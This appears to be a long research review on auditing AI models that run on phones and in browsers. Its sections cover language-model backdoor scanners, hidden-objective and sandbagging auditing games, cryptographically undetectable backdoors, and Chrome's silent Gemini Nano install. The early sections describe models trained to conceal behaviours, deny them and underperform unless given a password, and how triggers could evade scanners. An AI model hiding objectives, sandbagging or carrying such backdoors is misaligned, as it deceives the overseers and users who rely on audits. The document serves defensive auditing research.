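This is the most useful result so far for auditing language models on phones, but the evidence is narrower than the figure of 47 models suggests. The 41 models all had the same backdoor trigger and response. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a one-in-four chance of flagging none of the 13.

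Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use triggers that depend on context, or train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. The scanner also needs the model's files, so it can't check an encrypted model unless someone supplies a readable copy. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and that the researchers haven't tried it on models that also process images or sound. The scanner wouldn't work on the road-sign reader, which has no text to reproduce.

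Results from other tools also show why auditors should be careful with published detection rates. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two recent methods on their own models, and neither did as well as its original paper had reported. One of them, ICLScan, caught only a third of the 12 backdoors in Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, even when the researchers supplied a description of what the backdoor did. The researchers' own scanner caught all of them, but its detection rates would probably also fall somewhat if other people tested it on their own backdoors.

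An auditor can sometimes learn roughly what a trigger is about without finding a working trigger. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases such as "you are now deployed" for a model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. For another model, whose trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it produced prompts asking the model to play an archaic character. None of these prompts set off either backdoor. They would give an investigator a good lead, but would hardly be enough evidence for an app store to remove an app.

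### Inspecting internal activity

A backdoored model has to react to its trigger somewhere in its calculations, and an auditor who can read the model can look for that reaction. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from the French research institute Inria, examined language models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that are easier to interpret. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly.

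The researchers already knew the triggers, so they could compare prompts with and without them. An auditor checking an unfamiliar app can't make that comparison. The results would be more useful after an incident, when investigators have examples of the trigger and want to recognize it in future inputs.

The study also found that switching off a feature that detects the trigger doesn't necessarily stop the behavior. Changing other features, which carry the signal through the model, could suppress it. An auditor who disabled the trigger detector might therefore wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

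### Comparing with a clean copy

Many apps use a public model that the developer has retrained, so an auditor may be able to compare the app's version with the original. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues describe earlier work in which an AI agent compared models' internal activity before and after retraining. That agent identified the subject of the new training data much more accurately than agents that could only ask the model questions. If a landmark-recognition app used a retrained public model, a similar comparison might reveal that the retraining had involved faces.

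*Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) tested model comparison through a game. One team trained two similar models, one clean and one with a hidden harmful behavior, and the other team had to pick the compromised one. With image classifiers, the best method was right every time, but only when the investigators had hints about the behavior. Few of these methods carried over to language models, where the investigators also needed hints.

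An auditor of a phone app would often have a harder task than these investigators, who knew that exactly one of the two models was compromised. The app's developer may have retrained the model for a legitimate purpose and then quantized it, which changes weights throughout the file. The auditor would then have to find one malicious change among many legitimate ones.

### What helps people find a hidden objective

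In 2025 Anthropic asked four teams to investigate a language model that it had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The teams didn't know the objective, which the model concealed, but three of the four found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

This shows that people can sometimes find a hidden objective without knowing it in advance. But four teams and one model are too few to show which kinds of access help most, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test. They used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and to deny it. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end. The agent could always chat with the model normally, and the table shows its success rate with one additional tool.

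| Further tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Writing the beginning of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

For the three tools that helped most, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts. Without this help, the agent did no better with the same tools than with chat alone, and it often didn't use them at all. An auditor therefore needs both access and a good way to use it.

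These three tools require control over the exact text the model receives, but they don't require reading the model's weights. An auditor with a readable model file has that control, but someone limited to an app's chat window usually doesn't, because the app adds its own instructions to everything the user types.

Tools for looking inside the model were less successful overall but sometimes made a large difference. The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone, and in 8 of 16 when it also had sparse autoencoders. On the models trained most effectively to hide their behavior, these tools slightly lowered the success rate, apparently because they distracted the agent.

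One of the hidden behaviors works much like a backdoor. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this by chatting with the model, and none of the internal tools helped. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users from Anthropic. The agent then identified the behavior in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

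These rates may be too low for auditors working today, since the agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. They may also be too high, because the researchers trained each behavior into the model separately, which can leave clearer traces than ordinary training does. Every model in the main test had a planted behavior, so the results don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

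*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, did test for false accusations. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability in a test. One team prepared five language models, three of them honest and two that performed badly on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models.

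After 160 hours, the investigators had classified one of the five models correctly. They had missed a sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. The first team had given some models harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, which made them look suspicious and confused the tools that examined internal activity. The investigators then got another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, and classified two of the five correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

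Retraining on a single correct example from the relevant test restored the sandbagging models to full performance. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues had only one team of investigators, facing opponents who were trying to fool them, so the results don't give a general error rate. But a dishonest developer would also try to fool auditors. The AI Security Institute notes that the methods which showed promise need deeper access than outside evaluators often get. Auditors also can't easily retrain phone models, because the files are usually set up for inference.

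### Backdoors that no practical test can detect

Better tools will catch more backdoors, but there is a mathematical limit to what they can do. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires another company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on its own data, but the company keeps a secret key that it can use to find a tiny change to any application, perhaps to the last digits of the loan amount, that will make the model approve the loan.

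To define "undetectable", suppose an auditor has a test, D, that flags some models as backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that a computer can run in a reasonable time, this difference is too small to matter:

|P(D flags a backdoored model) − P(D flags a clean model)|

For example, a test that flags 3% of clean models would also flag about 3% of backdoored ones. "A reasonable time" here means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial, such as the square or cube, of the model's size.

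Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if secure digital signatures exist, any model can be given a backdoor that auditors can't feasibly detect by only submitting inputs and seeing outputs. The backdoored model changes its answer only when the input contains something equivalent to a valid signature, so an auditor without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which it differs from the original. Even someone who had seen several inputs that trigger the backdoor couldn't make a new one.

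Their other result holds even against auditors who can read every weight and all the training data, but only for certain simple networks. The attacker uses the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. No practical test can distinguish the tampered numbers from random ones, provided certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. For one kind of network, these are problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the other, the problem is finding a faint pattern hidden in random data.

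Together, the results rule out a practical scanner that could certify any model as free of backdoors, but not one that finds many real backdoors, such as Microsoft's. Goldwasser and colleagues go further and conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible. That is fair for auditors who can't see inside the model, but too strong for those who can. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the second result covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Models on phones typically have many layers of trained weights.

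If a developer encrypts a model and lets auditors only run it, the first result applies, and a backdoor can be undetectable in any model. Auditors who can read the weights at least have a chance of noticing the parts added to create the backdoor.

Researchers have since extended the second result to deeper networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) describes a backdoor that even an auditor with unlimited computing power would have little chance of detecting from the weights. Someone who knows the backdoor's secret can change any input substantially while the model's output stays almost the same. In a face-comparison system, for example, this might make two different pictures register as the same person.

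The auditor's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring smaller factors, where n is how many numbers enter the first layer and m is how many leave it. If the first layer reduced the 150,528 numbers of Seek's photo to 100, the bound would be about 0.026. But the proof assumes that the first layer has random weights that training never changes, and that the later layers stretch or shrink differences between inputs only by a limited amount. An ordinary phone model is unlikely to meet these conditions.

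Bogdanov and colleagues also report that one of the 2022 backdoors for readable networks gives its owner no real advantage, a weakness Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. The owner gains little because someone without the key can fool the model at least as effectively by other means. The backdoor is still undetectable, but an attacker would have little reason to plant it.

### Why poisoned data is a weaker hiding place

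Many attackers would plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, for example by adding pictures of stop signs with stickers and labeling them as speed limit signs. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this method can't give the attacker the kind of advantage a secret key gives the owner of a digital signature.

If an attacker can teach a model a trigger rule by training it on labeled examples, an investigator with as many correctly labeled examples can recover that rule. Suppose the attacker needs 500 labeled pictures to teach the model which stickers count as triggers. An investigator with 500 similar pictures, correctly labeled as triggers or non-triggers, can train a model the same way to learn the same rule. A rule too complicated for the investigator's model to learn would also be too complicated for the attacker's.

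Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fit the proof. The attacker's success and the investigator's rose together when the secret rule was easy to learn, but neither did better than chance when the rule was as hard as a cryptographic problem.

This doesn't contradict the 2022 theorem, whose attackers hide the backdoor in the model's random starting numbers or build it in directly, without using the labels. It also doesn't help an auditor discover a backdoor, since the investigator needs labeled examples of the trigger. But if several cars had misread signs with similar stickers, investigators could use those signs to learn the general rule and block stickers the attacker hadn't used yet.

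### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may be possible to remove a backdoor from a model without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces methods for doing this and compares them to washing hands without first checking for germs.

The paper explains the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for some sums. Suppose someone has sabotaged 347 + 512. Instead of asking for that sum, the user picks a random number, say 200, and asks for 347 + 200 and 512 − 200. The program returns 547 and 312. The user then asks it to add those and gets the correct answer, 859. The saboteur can't prepare for these questions because the user chose the 200 at random.

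If the program gets 15% of random questions wrong, an attempt that uses three such questions fails at most 45% of the time. The user can repeat the process with different random numbers and take the most common answer, which will almost certainly be right.

Goldwasser and Shafer's team proved that similar methods work for some machine-learning models. The methods need only the model's outputs, so they could work on an encrypted model that an auditor can run but not read. But the correct answers must closely follow certain kinds of mathematical rule, such as a weighted sum of the inputs or a short series of yes-or-no questions. A simple loan model might qualify, but a melanoma checker probably wouldn't, because nobody can split a photo of a mole into two random photos and combine their diagnoses.

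For other models, the 2022 paper suggests adding random noise to each input to try to disrupt the trigger. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes, and an attacker who knows about the noise can design a trigger that survives it. Too much noise would also spoil the model's normal answers. The signature-based backdoors can also survive a little more training. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite experiments in which safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models, and one form of safety training made them harder to detect.

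A developer could also require proof that the supplier trained the model as agreed, using random numbers that the supplier didn't choose. This would block the 2022 attack on readable networks, which depends on tampering with those numbers. But producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training, and the developer must already have specified how to train the model. A small company can't do that if it's buying a finished melanoma checker because it doesn't know how to build one.

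## Can users tell when a local model is installed or running?

Auditors can't examine a model, and users can't refuse it, unless they know it exists. In spring 2026, many people discovered that Google Chrome had installed a language model on their computers. Some noticed only because their disks were filling up.

### A 4-gigabyte file called weights.bin

The file holds the weights of Gemini Nano, the language model that Chrome runs on laptops and desktop computers. Its folder is named "OptGuideOnDeviceModel", which few people would connect with AI. People had been mentioning the file in forums for more than a year.

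The complaints reached a much wider audience after May 4, 2026, when the computer scientist Alexander Hanff published *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* on his blog, That Privacy Guy. On April 23, Hanff had created a new Chrome profile for an automated privacy check of websites. A script opened the websites, and nobody used the keyboard or mouse. On April 29, during a routine cleanup, he found 4 GB of model weights in the profile.

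Hanff then checked the log macOS keeps of every file that programs create, change or delete. Chrome had created the folder at 16:38:54 on April 24 and moved the finished file into place at 16:53:22, less than 15 minutes later. It had also registered four smaller models, which Hanff says check text for safety and route requests. Chrome's own records listed the computer's graphics memory and showed that the browser had already test-run the model. The macOS log is strong evidence about one computer, because macOS writes it independently of Chrome.

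Other people found the file too, so Hanff's computer was not an isolated case. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* says its reporter found it on his own Mac. According to an article on the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC's website, the fact-checking site Snopes found it on three of six staff members' computers. Both checks were very small.

Google hasn't published how many computers received the model, so Hanff had to assume a number between 100 million and a billion. From that, he estimated that one round of downloads would cause 6,000 to 60,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions.

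He complained mainly that Chrome never asked for permission, which he considers a breach of European privacy law, and that it downloaded the file again if the user deleted it.

### Google's explanation

In a reply reported in 9to5Google's *Google Chrome takes up 4GB of storage on your computer for AI* (2026), Google said it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024, and that the model powers scam detection and tools for web developers "without sending your data to the cloud". Chrome removes the model when the computer runs low on resources, and in February Google began rolling out a switch to turn it off.

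The switch existed before the complaints. TechRadar's *You can now turn off the Google Chrome AI model* describes it in an experimental version of Chrome. But in Chrome 147, 9to5Google found the switch on a Windows computer and couldn't find it on a MacBook. So when Google pointed to the switch in May, some users didn't have it.

Google had explained the downloads to developers months earlier, in *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025). Chrome normally downloads the model when a website or browser extension first tries to use it. If the user's Chrome profile is new and scam detection is on, a website can also start the download just by checking whether the model is available.

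That might explain what happened to Hanff, whose day-old profile was opening one website after another. He instead points to a background-download setting that was active in the profile. Either way, Chrome installed the model without the user asking for anything.

A few days later, people on Reddit noticed that Chrome 148's settings no longer said that on-device models run "without sending your data to Google servers", as version 147's had. The German news site heise online confirmed the change on one of its own Macs. Hanff thought the promise had been false, was about to become false, or was one Google's lawyers didn't want to defend.

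Google was opening the model to websites, which can send the model's answers to any server. It may have dropped the words because it couldn't make that promise on every website's behalf. The missing words don't show that Chrome had begun to upload anything.

In August, Google updated its help page for users to say that Chrome needs about 20 GB of free space before it will download the model, although the model itself still takes up about 4 GB (Kerns, 2026, *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI*). *Chrome may use an extra 20 gigabytes of storage on your devices* (Brinkmann, 2026) presented this as a large increase from 4 GB. But the independent developer Voss had already quoted a 22 GB requirement from Google's developer pages in May, so Google was probably bringing the help page into line with those pages.

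Kerns also confirms the part of Hanff's complaint about deleting the files by hand, which doesn't stop Chrome from downloading them again. Turning off "On-device AI" in Chrome's system settings removes the models and prevents Chrome from reinstalling them.

Chrome's model attracted attention because it was so big. Apple's takes up even more space, and a Mac user can recover 7 GB by turning off Apple Intelligence, according to *How to Prevent Chrome Browser from Downloading 4GB of Local AI Model* (Cuevas, 2026). But the median model in the 2018 survey of Android apps was about 2,500 times smaller than Chrome's, so users would not notice the storage it took up.

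### Can any website run Chrome's model?

In *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, the security company TrendAI makes the more serious claim that once Chrome has installed the model, any website with a secure (HTTPS) connection can run it "with no consent prompt, no usage indicator, and no rate limit". TrendAI sells security products to companies, so it benefits if customers find browsers alarming, but Google's own documentation supports much of the claim.

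Websites can send text, pictures or sound to Gemini Nano and get text back, using commands that Google describes in *The Prompt API* (2025). Browser extensions have been able to do this since Chrome 138 and ordinary websites since Chrome 148. Google's instructions don't mention any dialog asking the user for permission.

According to Google, a website needs the user to click, tap or press a key on the page only if Chrome hasn't finished downloading the model. If the model is ready, the website can start using it at once. The draft standard *Writing Assistance APIs* has the same rule, and the Prompt API's draft relies on it.

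MDN's *Prompt API*, a page on Mozilla's reference site for web developers, says instead that a website always needs a recent user action, which it describes as a precaution against websites using the model without any interaction. A simple test page would show which account fits the current version of Chrome. The difference is small for most users, because a click on "Read more" would count, and they wouldn't know that it had allowed the website to run a model.

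A website can use the model only if the computer is powerful enough, and an advertisement embedded in a frame from another company can use it only if the main website allows it.

The evidence on usage indicators is weaker. Google's page describes none, but developers might not need to know about a small icon in the browser, whereas they would need to know about a permission dialog that interrupts the user. Google's *AI with Chrome* mentions an internal page that shows debugging details of prompts to Gemini Nano, but few users are likely to open it.

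The documentation describes a limit on how much text a session can hold, but none on how often a website can use the model. An earlier version of the commands called the text limit a "quota". Cáceres (2025), writing for the group at the standards body W3C that reviews the design of new web technologies, objected to this confusing name. The reviewers also worried that websites could use visitors' computers to do their processing for free, as some websites have done to secretly mine cryptocurrency.

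TrendAI's claim is therefore right about consent, and probably about the other two points. The claim doesn't mean that websites can use the model to search someone's computer. Google said in *Prompt API* (2025), the request that led to the W3C review, that the model has no access to the user's local data. A website can give the model only what the website already has, such as the words a visitor types into a form.

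The website could have sent those words to its own server anyway, but a local model makes analyzing them cheaper and harder to notice. In one of Google's examples, the model outputs "true" or "false" depending on whether a post is about pottery. A lender's website could use the same method to check whether an applicant's half-written message suggests money troubles. It could keep the one-word result even if the applicant deleted the message before sending it.

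Websites can also check whether the model is installed, more easily than many users can. Cáceres warned that two websites could recognize the same person by comparing download progress. The reviewers suggested that Chrome hide such details from websites and ask the user directly: "This site wants to download a 4 GB model onto your device."

The draft standard allows browsers to ask users before downloading a model but doesn't require them to. Google's *Inform users of model download* advises websites on how to tell visitors about the download. The W3C reviewers couldn't agree whether to support the Prompt API, and MDN notes that two browser makers oppose it.

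### What each observer can see

| Observer | Can notice | Would usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| User | Lost storage, battery drain, the camera or microphone indicator | Which model ran and what it concluded |
| Network monitor | Large downloads, and the fact that an app uploads something | Any calculation on the device |
| Company managing the device | Installed files, and settings that it controls | What a model inside an app received and returned |
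| Operating system | Apps' requests to its own models | The purpose of a model that an app runs itself |

iPhones and recent Android phones show a small indicator while an app uses the camera or microphone. On such a phone, it would have been on while TikTok's model estimated people's ages, but it would have looked exactly the same if they were only filming a dance. Instagram's model analyzed photos that people had picked from the phone, so the camera didn't need to be on at all.

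Battery use is an even vaguer sign. A model that runs constantly may drain the battery, but games drain it too, and a single inference uses too little power to notice.

A network monitor has a good chance of detecting the download of Chrome's model. According to Google's developer pages, each update is a complete new download, so every new version also creates several gigabytes of traffic. Running the model creates no traffic for the monitor to detect, unless a website or app sends the result somewhere.

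Users can also make the opposite mistake and assume that remote processing is local. Hanff found that the "AI Mode" button in Chrome's address bar sends questions to Google's servers. Someone who had just read about the 4 GB model on their computer could easily think that model was answering them.

A company that manages its employees' computers can do more than an ordinary user. It can search them for weights.bin, or disable the model through a company-wide policy, which makes Chrome delete it. But it loses some records it would have with an online service. An engineer writing on tianpan.co (2026) points out that running a model in the browser keeps users' prompts on their devices but deprives developers of the server logs they normally use to find faults. If an employee complained that a local model had summarized a contract wrongly, the company might have no record to check.

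The operating system can most easily observe the models it supplies. On Android, requests to Gemini Nano go through the AICore service, so Android could count how often each app makes them. An app with its own model, as TikTok had for vision, only uses processor time, as a game does. Chrome is an intermediate case, because the browser can identify which website is using Gemini Nano, while Windows or macOS can detect only that Chrome is busy.

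### Which claims can outsiders check?

Anyone with a suitable computer can check whether weights.bin is there, how big it is, and whether it returns after they delete it. A web developer can find out in an afternoon whether Chrome asks permission before a website uses the model. It is harder to check that nothing the user types into a local feature reaches Google.

The software that runs Gemini Nano in Chrome is open source, as Google explains in *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM*. So is Chromium's *Optimization Guide*, the part of the browser that receives models from Google. Outside researchers can read this code to learn how the browser is supposed to handle a model. But people install Google's own build of Chrome, and the public code alone doesn't prove what that build does, so researchers would also have to monitor the browser as it runs.

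Even for a simple test, auditors need to record which model they tested, because Chrome can change it. Chrome measures a computer's graphics performance and then chooses a version of Gemini Nano with either about 4 billion or about 2 billion weights. It looks for a new version whenever it starts and can switch models while the browser is open. It also checks daily for updates to the small sets of extra weights that adapt the model to particular tasks, such as proofreading. Websites can't read the version number, so an auditor who tests the model through a web page has to look it up on another of Chrome's internal pages.

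On Android, researchers could monitor a phone's network traffic for evidence against Google's promise that AICore has no direct internet access. They would find it harder to test the promise that AICore keeps no record of inputs or outputs, because they would have to show that no such record exists anywhere on the phone. If Google keeps this second promise, users get more privacy, but auditors have no history to examine.

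The Apple Intelligence Report, which Apple introduced on iPhones in 2024, lists requests that the phone has sent to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers. It helps users see when their data left the phone, but it isn't meant to show which apps ran a model locally, and it couldn't reveal what an app did with its own model.

### Would an indicator help?

A light that came on whenever any model ran would almost always be on, so people would soon ignore it, as they would a label reading "uses on-device AI".

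An indicator for particular uses would work better. Chrome could show an icon when a website runs Gemini Nano and ask for permission the first time, as browsers already do when a website requests the user's location. A phone could add a second symbol to the camera indicator when an app sends the camera image to one of the phone's own face-analysis models. But an app that included its own model could avoid the symbol, so the phone would have to rely on the developer to disclose the use honestly, as privacy labels do.

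### The privacy cost of keeping a log

A log would let people check afterwards which models had run. The most complete version would save the input and output of every inference, which would make it very useful to auditors but also one of the most sensitive files on the phone.

One person might use the diary app, ask a local assistant to summarize medical letters, and let the phone suggest replies to messages. Each app handles information about part of that person's life, and the log would put all of it in one file. A thief, a controlling partner or malware would need to open only that file. The log would also preserve data that is currently discarded, such as a mood score that an app uses only once.

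In the W3C review of the Prompt API, Cáceres raised the related concern that a rule against training on users' prompts doesn't stop anyone from storing, transmitting or retaining them. A similar rule for an audit log would have the same limit, even if the log was created for a good reason.

A phone could instead record only the app's name, the model, the type of input and the number of runs each day, without storing any pictures or scores. Apple's App Privacy Report already keeps a similar record on the device, showing which apps used the camera, microphone or location in the past seven days. Suppose the diary app's entry for Tuesday was "face analysis, 18,000 runs". That is equivalent to ten minutes of video at 30 frames a second, so someone who had taken one selfie that day would know something was wrong.

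Even such a short record can reveal something about a user, just as Webex's audio statistics could reveal what someone was doing. A log with exact times could show when someone was awake, or how often they opened an app for people with depression. Daily totals reveal less, but an auditor couldn't use them to check whether a model started when the camera opened.

Auditors could avoid much of this problem by keeping full logs only on test phones filled with invented data. Apps can sometimes detect researchers' monitoring tools, so Apple or Google could offer an official audit mode that apps can't detect. This mode would still miss features that were switched on only for other people.

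To learn about those people without reading their logs, auditors could borrow a survey technique from the 1960s called randomized response. Suppose 10,000 volunteers let their phones report whether a certain app had run face analysis without being asked. Each phone first makes a random choice, like tossing a coin. On heads it reports the truth, and on tails it reports "yes" or "no" at random. If p is the true share of affected phones, the expected share of "yes" reports is:

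0.5p + 0.25

If 3,000 of the 10,000 phones report "yes", the share is 0.30 and the estimate of p is about 0.10, or 10% of phones, give or take about two percentage points. A "yes" from a single phone reveals little about its owner, because the coin may have produced it. The method depends on the phone being able to detect that the app ran face analysis, so it would work for a model supplied by Apple or Google, but not for one like TikTok's.

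## Can audits keep up as local models become standard?

Software can search millions of apps for model files, but people still need a long time to find out what one app does with its model. App stores also have more apps to review than ever, apparently because AI has made apps so quick to write.

### More than 2,000 submissions an hour

Apple reviewed 9,100,620 app submissions in 2025 and rejected 23% of them, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. It reviewed 7.77 million in 2024, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025). Developers may submit the same app several times, so there were fewer apps than submissions.

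The pace has since doubled. Apple told Mobilegamer.biz in October that it had processed an average of 378,000 submissions a week over the previous 12 weeks, compared with about 175,000 a week in 2025 (*App Store review times are being dragged down*, 2026). Burkhardt (2026), in *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood*, blames vibe coding, in which someone describes an app and an AI model writes the code.

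If 5% of those submissions contained a model and one person could audit a model in a day, Apple would need 3,780 full-time auditors. The 5% is an invented figure, and a day is optimistic for an audit like the TikTok study.

Apple doesn't publish how many apps it rejects for hidden behavior. It does list the ten rules it cited most often when removing apps from the store in 2025, and the ban on hidden features isn't among them. The tenth rule accounted for 158 removals, so Apple removed at most 158 apps under the ban. It may have treated some apps with hidden features as fraud, which accounted for 90,608 removals.

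Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes, rechecks apps after publication, and uses generative AI to help its human reviewers find malicious patterns. Google doesn't mention testing the models inside apps when it describes these checks. It also doesn't say how many apps developers submit.

In 2025 Google stopped 1.75 million apps from reaching the Play store, down from 2.36 million the year before, heise online reported. Google credits its preventive measures for the drop. That may be right, but without the number of submissions, outsiders can't tell whether developers submitted fewer bad apps or Google missed more of them.

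### Who has to wait

Several game studios told Mobilegamer.biz that Apple's app reviews now sometimes took weeks instead of the day or two they expected. One had waited more than a week for Apple to review five apps that Google had approved within 24 hours. Another complained that rejections seemed automated and that reviewers overlooked its notes and test accounts. The studios stayed anonymous to protect their relationships with Apple, so readers can't check their claims.

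Apple said reviews take 1.5 days on average, or 14 hours for minor updates. It also said that it prioritizes updates to existing apps and that some new apps take longer. The studios and Apple could both be right. If 95% of submissions took one day and 5% took 11 days, the average would be 1.5 days, but almost 19,000 submissions a week would take 11 days.

The studios said Google's review times had not increased, but Gultsch (2026), who publishes the Android messaging app Conversations, complained in September that Google's reviews regularly took more than a week. He too blamed AI-made apps. In October he had been waiting three weeks for Google to release an update.

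These delays are in ordinary app review, which doesn't include testing models. Apple has responded partly with more automation. If reviewers do overlook developers' notes, that weakens one of the few ways Apple learns about a model with no visible output. Quick reviews of minor updates help honest developers, but a minor update can also contain a new model.

### What the tools can automate

West and colleagues spent about 18 months studying TikTok and Instagram before they posted their paper in March 2024. That time included inventing the method and writing up the results, so a second study would presumably go faster.

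Ren, Zuo and colleagues automated part of the work in *DeMistify*. Their tool finds a model inside an Android app, identifies the code that runs it, and runs the model on test inputs. It got meaningful results from most of the popular apps in their study, including 88% of the 821 apps whose models used private formats. Private formats therefore hinder reading a model much more than running it.

| Method | Apps covered | What the auditor learns |
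|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (Li and colleagues) | 7.26 million | Whether an app appears to use AI |
| Automated running of models (Ren and colleagues) | 1,511 | What the model returns for chosen inputs |
| Close observation of the running app (West and colleagues) | 2 | When the model runs, on what, and some of what happens next |

DeMistify's apps date from 2021, and the tool doesn't work on apps that common unpacking software can't open. It also runs the model on the auditor's inputs, so it doesn't show when the app would have run the model on its own.

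Wu, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models*, built a tool to help app stores test the models inside apps, which they say are hard to test automatically because each one is closely tied to the code around it. The tool rebuilds the model, along with the code that prepares its input and interprets its output, in a form that testing software can use. They tested 100 different commercial models and found robustness problems in 56%, meaning that changes to the inputs too easily caused errors. A store could run such a test before approving an app, but the test wouldn't show whether the app had told its users about the model.

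Automation was less successful with Apple's own models. Agyemang and colleagues put 855 compiled models through a converter meant to make them run in standard desktop software. It worked for 155, or 18%. Most of the others used an older structure that the converter couldn't handle.

### Ten thousand false alarms

Even a very accurate scanner can overwhelm the people who have to check its results. The numbers in this example are invented.

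Suppose a store has one million models and 100 of them are bad. A scanner catches 95% of the bad models and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It flags 95 bad models and 1% of 999,900 good ones, which is 9,999. The share of flags that are right is:

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

If investigating each flag took one person a day, the whole list would take about 40 years of work. Most of the developers under investigation would have done nothing wrong.

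Now suppose the store runs a second check, just as accurate, on the flagged models only, and then a third on whatever remains:

| Checks a model has failed | Bad models | Good models | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two | about 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| Three | about 86 | about 1 | 99% |

Two checks cut the list from about 10,000 models to 190, but the store then misses about ten bad models instead of five. A third check raises the number missed to 14.

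This works only if the checks are independent, meaning that a good model wrongly flagged by one check is no more likely than any other good model to be wrongly flagged by the next. Two scanners that look for unusual weights would probably flag the same harmless oddities. If the second check wrongly flagged half of the good models that the first had wrongly flagged, about 5,000 false alarms would remain, and fewer than 2% of the flags would be right. Pairing a file scanner with a recording of the running app would work better, because the two methods examine different things and should make different mistakes.

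The store could also scan fewer models. It might scan only the 20,000 models in apps that use the camera and serve advertisements. If 80 of the 100 bad models were among them, one check would give 76 true alarms and 199 false ones, so about 28% of the flags would be right without a second scanner. But the store would never scan the other 20 bad models, and developers would soon learn which apps it skipped.

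A false-alarm rate of 1% may also be too optimistic. To be 95% confident that a scanner's rate is below 1%, researchers would have to test it on about 300 clean models without a false alarm. Microsoft's backdoor scanner raised no false alarms, but the test covered only 13 clean models.

### Why an audit goes out of date

An audit covers one version of a model, and users may not keep that version for long. iPhones update apps automatically by default, and Apple counted an average of 46.6 billion automatic updates a week in 2025. The researchers who studied TikTok and Instagram found a new model when they returned to Instagram after publishing their results, they reported in Communications of the ACM.

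Different phones can also have different AI models at the same time, as with Google Play's AI packs. Google lets developers list up to 10,000 handset models in one entry of the file that assigns versions to phones. A phone that matches no entry gets a default version, which may contain no AI model. Google could test every version, but an outside auditor would need many phones.

Apple's text-message filters also differ by language. The Indian English and Brazilian Portuguese filters have nearly the same design, but the US English filter is a different kind of network and takes its input in a different form. Agyemang and colleagues tested two of the filters on one set of 20 messages and found that the Indian English filter labeled all of them correctly, while the newer of two Brazilian filters labeled only 11 correctly. Twenty messages is a very small sample, and a single set may not be fair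 to both languages, but an auditor clearly can't test one filter and assume the others behave the same way.

Auditors also need tools for many model formats. The Apple models came in nine generations of Apple's format, all still in use, and Huang and colleagues list two other common formats for phone models. More than half of the apps in the DeMistify study used private formats.

Add-on weights multiply the number of model versions an auditor has to test. If Chrome had ten sets for each of its two sizes of Gemini Nano, there would be 20 combinations, and any of them could change the next day.

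Even a language model that doesn't change is harder to test than a classifier, because software can't simply check its answers against labels. A person or another AI model has to judge, for example, whether a paragraph about someone's notes contains an unwelcome conclusion, and both make mistakes.

### One model in many apps

Many apps share models, which gives auditors a big advantage. Only about 3,000 of the 16,500 model files that Nayan and colleagues found were distinct, so an auditor who examined each distinct model once would avoid more than 80% of the work.

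An app store could spot exact copies by their hashes and many retrained versions by their similarity to public models. *NeuroDeX* (2025) describes researchers who matched models in Android apps to those in TensorFlow Hub, Google's collection of public models.

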